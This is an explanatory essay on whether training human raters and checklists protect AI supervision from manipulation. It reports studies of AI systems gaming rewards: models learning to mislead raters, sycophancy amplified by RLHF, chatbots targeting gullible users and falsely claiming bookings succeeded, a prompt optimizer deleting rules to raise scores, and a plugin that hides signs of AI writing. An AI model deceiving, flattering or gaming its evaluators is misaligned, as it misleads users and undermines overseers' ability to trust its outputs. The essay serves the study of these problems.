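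## How does training an AI on human approval teach it to exploit errors?

A rater who practises on a model's answers can learn which of her judgments to trust. What she learned may become outdated once the developer trains the model on her judgments, because training changes which mistakes the model makes. Bias would lead her to misjudge answers from any source, including a textbook, but manipulation also depends on the model, which has learned to produce the kinds of mistake she overlooks.

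A system can exploit scoring errors without intending to, even when there is no human rater. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions and kept the changes that raised the agent's score. Because of a bug, one test case had the wrong label, so the agent lost marks for correctly pointing out missing tax clauses. The program then deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

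### A hundred ways to be wrong

Suppose a model's answers can be wrong in 100 equally common ways, and a rater misses 10 of them. At first, she approves 10% of the wrong answers. When the model is trained on her approval, the 90 kinds of mistake she catches score badly and become rare, while the 10 kinds she misses score as well as correct answers. Eventually nearly all of the model's remaining wrong answers are of those 10 kinds, so she approves nearly all of its wrong answers, even though her judgement is no worse than before.

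She then takes a course, after which she misses only two kinds of error. She now approves 2% of the original model's wrong answers instead of 10%. But if the developer trains the model on her new verdicts, its errors can shift to the two kinds she still misses, and she may again approve nearly all of its wrong answers. Anyone who tested the course on a fixed set of answers would see only the fall from 10% to 2%.

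One reply is that two gaps are harder to find than ten. That is true, but how much it matters depends on optimisation pressure, the force with which training selects outputs for the approval they win. A simple way to apply such pressure is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the question is too hard for the model, so that all n answers are wrong, each in a random way. The chance that at least one of them gets past the rater is

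1 − (1 − share of mistakes she misses)ⁿ

| Number of answers (n) | Rater misses 10 kinds in 100 | Rater misses 2 kinds in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The course therefore helps a lot if the developer chooses among ten answers, but hardly at all with a thousand. RLHF can involve scoring many thousands of answers, and a model that finds a gap on one question can exploit it on others. Even under such strong pressure, closing gaps still helps if the remaining ones are so rare that the model never finds them, or if the developer stops training early. It can also help if the model can answer correctly, because correct answers are approved too.

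Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the pressure increases. Human labels are expensive, so they had a large reward model play the part of the raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected a language model's answers for the scores that the smaller models gave. Quality, as judged by the large model, at first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed the formula

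quality = d(α − βd)

Here quality starts at zero, d measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly scoring errors reduce that rate. Quality peaks when d reaches α/2β and returns to zero at α/β. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000.

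With larger reward models and more comparisons, the answers were better and declined less, which supports the reply that a reward model with fewer gaps is harder to exploit. However, the simulated rater in this experiment was right by definition. The extra comparisons helped the reward models predict the rater's judgments more accurately, but they could not have corrected a rater's mistakes.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's average error is low enough, a system trained on it cannot do much worse than the best possible one. But no single level of error is low enough for every situation, mainly because developers measure the error on one set of answers, and training then moves the system towards answers that were rare in that set.

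### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on approval increases it. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives each reply with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(β × score)

where β now stands for the optimisation pressure. Suppose a model is equally likely to agree with a user's mistake or to correct it, and agreeing always scores one point more. At a pressure of 1, the trained model agrees 73% of the time, and at a pressure of 3 it agrees 95% of the time. If correcting the user scores one point more, the same pressures reduce agreement to 27% and 5%. So pressure can make a model more honest or less, depending on which replies score higher.

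To test when reward models favor agreement over correction, researchers added a mistaken belief, such as a user's guess at the answer, to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of several replies, made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

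Raters favoured the truth more often than not, but averages can mislead when training optimises strongly for approval. Such training favours the highest-scoring replies, so a few replies that agree with the user and score very high can outweigh many that score badly. Raters could reward honesty in most comparisons and still end up with a more sycophantic model.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, since they may hold the misconception in the question. If so, having someone else rate the answers would help without any training for the raters, but nobody has tested this.

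Training also amplifies raters' preference for long answers. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarizes earlier research, which found that much of the measured improvement from training on preferences comes from longer answers.

### Did ordinary training teach a model to mislead people?

The best-known experiment with real people appears in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). In one task, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each one, which they could run on their own test inputs. All the evaluators first completed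 a practice round, and the researchers then dismissed the careless ones.

The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one based on general chatbot preferences. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
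|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In Wen and colleagues' study, people's approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programs. The models hardly became more accurate, although people approved their work more often. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they spent at least as long on the trained models' answers. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, approval of wrong answers rose far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the increase.

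In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report problems in the code for this experiment, which they had planned to build on. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward answers only for sounding plausible, not for being correct. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o compared these shortened passages with the originals and judged that about 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

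They then corrected the version that used general chatbot preferences. This time they gave both models the full passage, which required a newer language model that could process longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. It had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, in the original experiment. Higher scores now came with better answers, so the corrected experiment did not support the original claim.

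In their correction, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not ask people to judge the new model's answers. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the scores rose, so part of the original result must have come from the older model or its prompts. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. Nobody has published a corrected version of that task.

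The two teams still disagree, though less than their papers' titles suggest. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. They doubt that the experiment shows how often this happens with paid raters, and think the reported effects are probably much too large. Wen's team replied that they withheld the passages from the reward models on purpose, since a hurried person can't check a long text either. They maintain that the deception was unintended, because they never told the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so.

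No one disputes that people approved the trained models' wrong answers more often, but it is unclear whether an ordinary training run would produce such models. In the example with 100 kinds of mistake, a model that cannot answer correctly shifts toward the mistakes the rater misses. Wen and colleagues' reading model was mostly unable to answer correctly without the passages. Once it could see them, it learned to answer correctly instead. Exploitation is therefore most likely on questions that are too hard for the model to answer and that the rater cannot check.

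### Learning which users to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users described a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made 2% of these users gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and likely to approve if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage these users while still giving everyone else sound advice. It told them apart by the background information supplied with each conversation.

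This kind of targeting is hard to notice. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98⁵⁰). After training, the chatbots often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language. Targeting also limits what educating users could achieve, because even if a course protected 98% of them, a chatbot that could recognise the rest could still learn to exploit them.

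The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. In another setting, a booking system failed and users disliked being told so, and the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of wanting them. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce harmful encouragement, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

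None of these users were real, and the researchers chose their weaknesses. Paid raters should also be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Unless raters judge conversations they took part in, the model can learn only what works on raters in general.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

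OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' ratings as a new reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed because OpenAI changed several things at once.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were poor evidence, since a model trained to please users is likely to please them in a trial too. The experts' doubts were better evidence because the new reward had not trained the model to win their approval. OpenAI has since said that it will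 test for sycophancy before a release and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when users' ratings are good.

### When the raters are right

Training can amplify a fault even if no rater makes a mistake. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model whose better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant feature, such as the word "AI". Raters who correctly picked the better of two answers therefore also tended to pick the one with the feature. In a survey of human raters, the word appeared only in the preferred answer in 36% of comparisons, and only in the rejected answer in 1.3%.

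The comparisons did not record why one answer was preferred, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality. After training on these preferences, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. Models built the same way, but with brand names or political propaganda in place of the word, also produced more of that content under best-of-n sampling. When the answers with and without the word were equally good, the word did not become more common.

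No rater was fooled into a mistaken verdict here, so this is not manipulation in that sense, and training the raters to judge better would not have helped. A reward model that matched their preferences more closely would not have been enough either. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models that preferred answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-n sampling with these models still selected more answers that contained the word, because those answers were better in other ways. Existing methods for making reward models more robust either failed to stop the increase or lost much of the improvement in quality. The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and the unwanted feature, and it is not known whether ordinary training produces such links by itself.

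## Can people be trained to resist manipulation?

Training can easily make people more suspicious, but it is harder to teach them to tell honest messages from manipulative ones. Raters need that skill once a model has learned from their earlier approvals which mistakes they miss. Most of the evidence comes from training people to resist other people, such as fraudsters, liars and publishers of false news.

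### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose raters flag 60% of misleading items and 30% of honest ones before a course, and 75% and 46% afterwards. Testing them only on misleading items would make the course look successful, because it would leave out the rise in honest items flagged.

Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists such as Gawronski apply to judgements of fake news, separates two things that a course might change. Sensitivity is how well a person separates good items from bad. The criterion is how readily the person calls any item bad. The theory assumes that every item gives the rater some sense that something is wrong, usually a stronger one if the item is misleading, and that she flags whatever exceeds her threshold. If the strength of that feeling follows a bell curve for each kind of item, with the same width, then sensitivity is the distance between the two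 peaks. Its usual name is d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of misleading items flagged) − z(share of honest items flagged)

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For these raters,

before: z(0.60) − z(0.30) = 0.253 + 0.524 ≈ 0.78

after: z(0.75) − z(0.46) = 0.674 + 0.100 ≈ 0.77

The course lowered the trainees' threshold for flagging something but did not change their sensitivity (d′). A d′ of 0 means guessing. For comparison, the laypeople who approved 95% of accurate medical answers and 87% of doubtful ones had a d′ of about 0.5. The teachers who disagreed with 44% of altered AI scores and 10% of sound ones had a d′ of about 1.1.

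Extra suspicion makes raters flag more honest outputs, and the rarer misleading outputs are, the more honest ones they flag for each misleading one they catch. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are misleading, the course leads raters to catch 15 more of them and to flag 144 more honest ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a misleading output does about ten times as much harm as rejecting an honest one, which might be true for someone approving an AI agent's commands. But extra suspicion doesn't help when a rater compares two outputs, as in most RLHF, because she becomes equally suspicious of both. With a d′ of 0.78, she would pick the honest output over the misleading one about 71% of the time, both before and after the course.

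### Phishing

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page. The training was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and it was either general or specific to the email that had fooled them. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

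Across all the emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital also required a longer security course every year, and employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

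The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who started one without finishing. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed the plain page showed no such benefit. But the exercise took more effort to complete than the page, so it may have selected careful people more strongly.

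An earlier trial had a worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for a fake email. That half later clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the other half. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. The page may therefore have made some employees less careful. Employees could ignore the page, so the trial doesn't show what compulsory training would do.

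The design of the page people see after clicking may matter too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake emails at a university. Employees who clicked in one round were more likely to click in the next, mostly because some people are always more prone to click. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this increase, while pages that marked the warning signs on the email made it slightly larger. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study cannot show what would have happened without one.

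We can't tell from these studies whether training improved sensitivity, because they counted clicks on simulated phishing emails but didn't measure how people treated legitimate ones. Ho and colleagues describe a later experiment by Lain's team in which trained employees did no better than employees who had only been warned about the consequences of failing again. Employees learn nothing about phishing from such a warning, so training may also have helped mostly by making them more cautious.

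Caution can go too far. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, a trial of training by voice assistant, one participant who had learned that fraudsters pose as figures of authority rejected a genuine email because it came from a mayor's office.

A banner above the fake emails warning that they looked suspicious did help in Lain and colleagues' trial. Employees who saw a short banner clicked 1,427 times and those who saw a detailed one 1,289 times, compared with 3,964 times for those who saw none. The banner marked the specific email to distrust, which training cannot do. In ordinary use, though, a filter has to recognise the email before a banner can appear, and it will miss some.

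The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 people, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. About half the reports of real emails were about harmless ones, but an automatic filter sorted most of these, leaving only 689 to be checked by hand over 15 months. The company could therefore stop an attack that would have fooled many of its employees. RLHF usually pools raters' verdicts, so the majority can outweigh the one rater who noticed a trick. A developer could instead treat a single well-explained objection as a reason to check the output.

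### Detecting lies

Studies of lie detection do measure how people treat honest statements. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with untrained ones. Training improved overall accuracy by g = 0.33, which means the average trained person did better than about 63% of untrained people. In the eleven studies that reported results for lies and truths separately, trained people were better at recognising lies (g = 0.42) but hardly any better at recognising truths (g = 0.06).

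Training that improves people's accuracy on lies but not on truths still makes them better at telling the two apart, as well as more likely to call a statement a lie. Suppose that untrained people call 50% of lies and 40% of truths lies, and that training raises the first figure to 60% and leaves the second unchanged. Then d′ rises from 0.25 to 0.51. If training had only made people more suspicious, they would have done worse on truths.

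The gain starts from a very low level, though. In this example, with equal numbers of lies and truths, people go from 55% right to 60%. Liars give few reliable signs of lying, so there is not much for a course to teach. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a popular course on noticing fleeting facial expressions, a bogus course or no training. Those who took the real course were no better than the others at judging videos of liars and truth-tellers.

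Hauch and colleagues found larger effects when training concentrated on what people say rather than on their faces or voices. This is mildly encouraging for raters, who mostly judge text. But the signs of lying in a person's story come from the effort of making it up and keeping it consistent. There is no particular reason to expect the same signs in a model's answer, especially one that is wrong without any intention to deceive.

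### Inoculation against misinformation

Inoculation means showing people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explaining it, so that they will resist the technique later. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and offering a false choice between two options. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, those who watched the videos were better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. A further test on YouTube involved 22,632 people.

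Other researchers used games to teach manipulation techniques. In *Bad News*, for example, the player runs a site that spreads false stories. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of such games. Players had become more likely to call news false, even when it was true, and no better at telling true news from false.

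Part of the dispute is about how to measure the benefit. Many studies ask people to rate how reliable each headline is, then subtract the average rating of false headlines from that of true ones. Higham has warned that this difference can grow even if people get no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Suppose a woman rates two false headlines 4 and 6 out of 7, and two true ones 5 and 7. The averages are 5 and 6, a gap of 1. After a game, she rates the false headlines 1 and 5, and the true ones 4 and 7. The gap is now 2.5, but only because she uses the scale differently. She still ranks the four headlines in the same order, with one false headline above a true one.

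Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore measured how often people rated a random true headline above a random false one, regardless of whether they tended to rate all headlines high or low. Someone guessing would score 50%, and someone who always rated true headlines above false ones would score 100%. Stafford reports in *Helping people spot misinformation* that another team collected new data the following year and also found that people became more suspicious but no better at telling true from false.

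The largest reanalysis so far, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), contradicts them. Across 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, it found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information, without making them more suspicious in general. Two members of the team had helped make the videos, so the result should be independently confirmed, but this is not a reason to dismiss it. A separate analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants found instead that inoculation made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the two apart.

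Researchers who agree on the method and have tens of thousands of participants still disagree about whether sensitivity improves at all, so any improvement is probably small. It may also shrink outside the test. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation had only limited effects in a feed (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*). They point out that people who can name a technique when asked may not notice it while scrolling. Similarly, a 2024 Leiden University review of 69 studies, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, found that security training changed people's knowledge and attitudes much more than their behaviour.

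Training would probably help a rater who compares outputs all day more than a programmer who approves an agent's actions while thinking about something else. The rater's job is to look for faults, so she is closer to someone taking a test, while the programmer is closer to someone scrolling through a feed.

### When the persuader is an AI system

AI systems can now persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The figures below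 show how much each group changed people's ratings compared with a neutral chat on another topic.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Only the persuaders received training, so the experiment does not show whether training the listeners would have helped.

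In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An AI system held to the debaters' length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to change people's views more, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

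Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring for AI supervision, because raters judge an output within minutes of reading it.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models moved people towards a political position when told to argue for it, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information.

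### Good arguments should change minds

Changing one's mind because of a good argument is not a failure. Persuasion becomes manipulation, in the sense that matters for supervision, when the argument would have been just as convincing if it were wrong. A rater who drops a mistaken objection after a model points her to the right line of a manual has judged well, unless she would have dropped it just as readily for an invented quotation, in which case she reached the right answer by luck.

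In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. This is worrying because it suggests that people could not tell the two apart. The experiments do not show that people were wrong to change their views, since political questions seldom have an answer that everyone accepts.

The distinction also matters for judging warnings. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a language model set up to change their political views. Some first read a short notice that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. The notice cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60%), an average of about 2 points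 on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

This is a large effect for a few sentences, but every model in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show whether the notice helped people resist bad arguments or made them resist all arguments. The same problem arises when a study reports what share of misleading items people flag but not what share of honest ones. People's general trust in AI hardly fell, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the effect was targeted. That is weak evidence, since someone can trust AI in general and still discount everything a model says in a particular conversation. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings make people more discerning.

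If the notice weakens all arguments equally, its value depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model moves people by 8 points and argues for the correct side three times out of four. On average it moves them 4 points closer to the truth (8 × 0.75 − 8 × 0.25), and a notice that halves every change does harm by reducing this to 2 points. If the model is right only one time in four, it moves people 4 points away from the truth on average, and the same notice helps by reducing this to 2. Raters often judge models that are mostly right, so a general warning could make their verdicts worse even if it protects them from the occasional manipulative answer.

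### From human attackers to more capable ones

If training barely protects people from ordinary fraudsters, it is unlikely to protect them much better from an AI system that can use the same tricks and choose among them more skilfully. Success against human attackers is weaker evidence about AI, because a stronger attacker may find what the training left out. A security expert quoted by IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, points out that AI can already write phishing emails without the bad grammar that courses teach people to look for.

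In the hospital trial, switching from the weakest email to the strongest raised the share of people who clicked by 29 percentage points, about 17 times as much as training lowered it on average. Training had almost no effect against the strongest email, which 31.0% of untrained employees and 30.8% of trained ones clicked on. A fraudster has to guess which email will work best, whereas training a model on approval selects for whatever wins over its raters.

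In other ways, the human evidence may understate how much training can help. The hospital's employees were busy with other work and mostly closed the training page within seconds, whereas a developer can pay raters to finish a long course and take their time over each answer. A phishing email also has to fool someone only once, while a rater can look up a claim or ask for a second opinion. The phishing trials show that brief, optional training does little for distracted people, but they are poor evidence about what a serious course could do for professional raters.

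Limiting what the persuader can send may be more reliable than training the person who receives it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems lost their advantage over coached debaters when they had to write short messages at human speed. A developer could limit how much a model may write in defence of its answer. This would not make the model harmless, because the restricted systems still persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did. A tight limit could also remove evidence that the rater needs.

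## Do checklists of known AI failures protect supervisors against new ones?

A checklist of known AI failures helps supervisors catch those failures but does little to protect against new ones. It can even worsen their judgement if they start to treat the listed signs as the faults themselves. But it costs far less than a course in resisting manipulation.

### What such lists contain

A checklist for raters might include padding, flattery, false confidence and invented citations, each of which can make an answer look better than it is.

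Other lists cover reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the task its designers intended. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) sorts reward hacks in programming tasks into 54 categories. It also provides 517 sample records of such tasks, which developers can use to test whether a model notices the hacks.

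Wikipedia's advice page *Signs of AI writing* is a detailed public example of such a checklist. According to *Les bénévoles de Wikipédia ont passé des années à répertorier les indices*, a French account of its history, volunteers began hunting for AI-generated articles in late 2023, marked more than 500 for review, and published their list in August 2025. The list includes inflated claims of importance, opinions credited to unnamed experts, and words that chatbots overuse. Editors use these signs to find text that may have worse, less visible problems.

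### What a list does for a rater

Looking for listed faults may make a rater less likely to notice others. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) describes experiments that suggest this. Students heard a different series of digits in each ear, knowing they would have to repeat only one series, and had to tap the desk whenever they heard a letter in either ear. They noticed about 80% of the letters in the ear they were attending to and about 23% of those in the other. Rating an answer is much more complicated than listening for letters, though, so the effect on raters may differ.

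A list also aids memory, since a rater who knows that models invent citations may still forget to check for invented ones late in the day. Raters who use the same list penalise the same faults, which reduces random disagreement, but they may then all overlook the same things.

All this assumes that future failures will resemble past ones. The ibuprofen answer would pass the list for raters above, because it hedges its claims and contains no flattery, padding or citations, but it leaves out the blood test. Training on raters' approval makes such failures more common, as in the example with 100 kinds of mistake.

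### When avoiding errors makes ratings less accurate

Employers were giving managers lists of errors to avoid long before anyone rated AI output. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reviews research on these courses, which concentrated on two errors in rating employees. Halo means giving someone similar marks for every quality, usually because of a general impression. Leniency means giving marks that are too high overall. Trainers explained the errors and told managers not to make them, and studies repeatedly found that the managers then made fewer.

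Researchers mostly assumed that the ratings had therefore become more accurate. By 1981 only three published studies had checked, and none found an improvement. In one, by Bernardin and Pence in 1980, people who had taken the course rated less accurately than untrained people.

Stamoulis explains that the courses replaced one response pattern with another. They defined errors by how the marks looked, regardless of how well anyone worked, so people learned to give lower and more varied marks. But because employers try to hire and keep good workers, many employees may deserve high marks, and someone who is good at one part of a job may well be good at others.

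Suppose an employee deserves 6 out of 7 for both punctuality and quality of work. Before the course, a manager gives 7 and 6. Afterwards, the manager gives 6 and 4. The later marks show less leniency and less halo, but they are off by one point on average instead of half a point.

Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to a course on errors, a course on accuracy, both or neither, and had them rate people on video. The error course reduced the halo effect but did not improve accuracy. The accuracy course, which taught people what to look for and how to use the rating scale, improved accuracy. People who took both courses were less accurate than those who took only the accuracy course, so learning about the errors seems to have undone some of the benefit.

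The accuracy course resembles what researchers now call frame-of-reference training. Raters discuss what good, average and poor work looks like for each quality, practise on sample cases, and then learn the correct ratings and the reasons for them. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many studies and found that this training improves accuracy. In a 1988 study by Hedge and Kavanaugh, which Stamoulis describes, it slightly improved accuracy but increased halo, one of the errors that the older courses tried to remove.

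The evidence that error training fails to help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm, because several studies found no change in accuracy. Stamoulis notes that frame-of-reference courses often included practice and feedback that the error courses lacked, which may explain part of their advantage. But practice alone is probably not enough, because Borman's 1979 error course included it and did not improve accuracy.

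If the same thing happens with AI output, raters who learn that long answers may be padded will start to prefer short ones, even those that leave out something important. Unlike general suspicion, suspicion of length counts against only the longer of two answers, so it changes which one raters prefer, and the reward model learns to favour short answers.

### A list that became a writing guide

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a free add-on for Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. It tells the model to avoid 24 patterns from Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing. An Ars Technica report, which SoylentNews reprinted in part, quotes Chen as saying the list is so detailed that "you can just tell your LLM to... not do that". The tool will update itself whenever Wikipedia's editors update the list, according to *This plugin uses Wikipedia's AI-spotting guide*.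 The documentation for *Humanizer* shows that another AI assistant, Hermes, now comes with the tool installed.

Some of the tool's changes improve the writing. In one example, a sentence calling the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute a pivotal moment becomes a plain statement of when the institute began and what it does. In another, "Experts believe it plays a crucial role" becomes a claim that cites a 2019 survey. That is an improvement if the survey exists, but a model that knows of no such survey could follow the example by inventing one. The invented source would be a worse fault than the vague wording, which would have given an editor a reason to check the claim.

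Wikipedia's editors foresaw this problem, and on their page they ask people not to treat the signs as the thing to fix, because "that could just make detection harder".

Chen removed the signs on purpose, but RLHF can have the same effect if raters mark down answers that show them. The model learns what is on the list from the raters' verdicts, even if it never sees the list.

Lists also go out of date as models change. Wikipedia's page groups overused words by period. ChatGPT was notorious for "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, but the word had become much less common by 2025. Its list for models from mid-2026 onward includes "dependable", "steady" and "quietly". An editor who still searched for "delve" would miss most new AI text and might wrongly accuse people who like the word.

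Suspicion of AI writing already affects honest writers. Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, reports that people are changing their vocabulary, sentences and punctuation so that nobody mistakes their work for AI text. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing lists perfect grammar as a sign that does not work, but people who have only heard that AI writes smoothly may still treat good grammar as evidence of AI.

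### What experienced readers notice

Some people can recognise AI text even when it is written to avoid detection. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave people sets of 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by AI models under the same headlines. Four people who seldom or never used chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, little better than guessing. Five people who often used chatbots for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 3.2, compared with 0.1 for the first group. The frequent users had received no training and were not told which of their answers were right.

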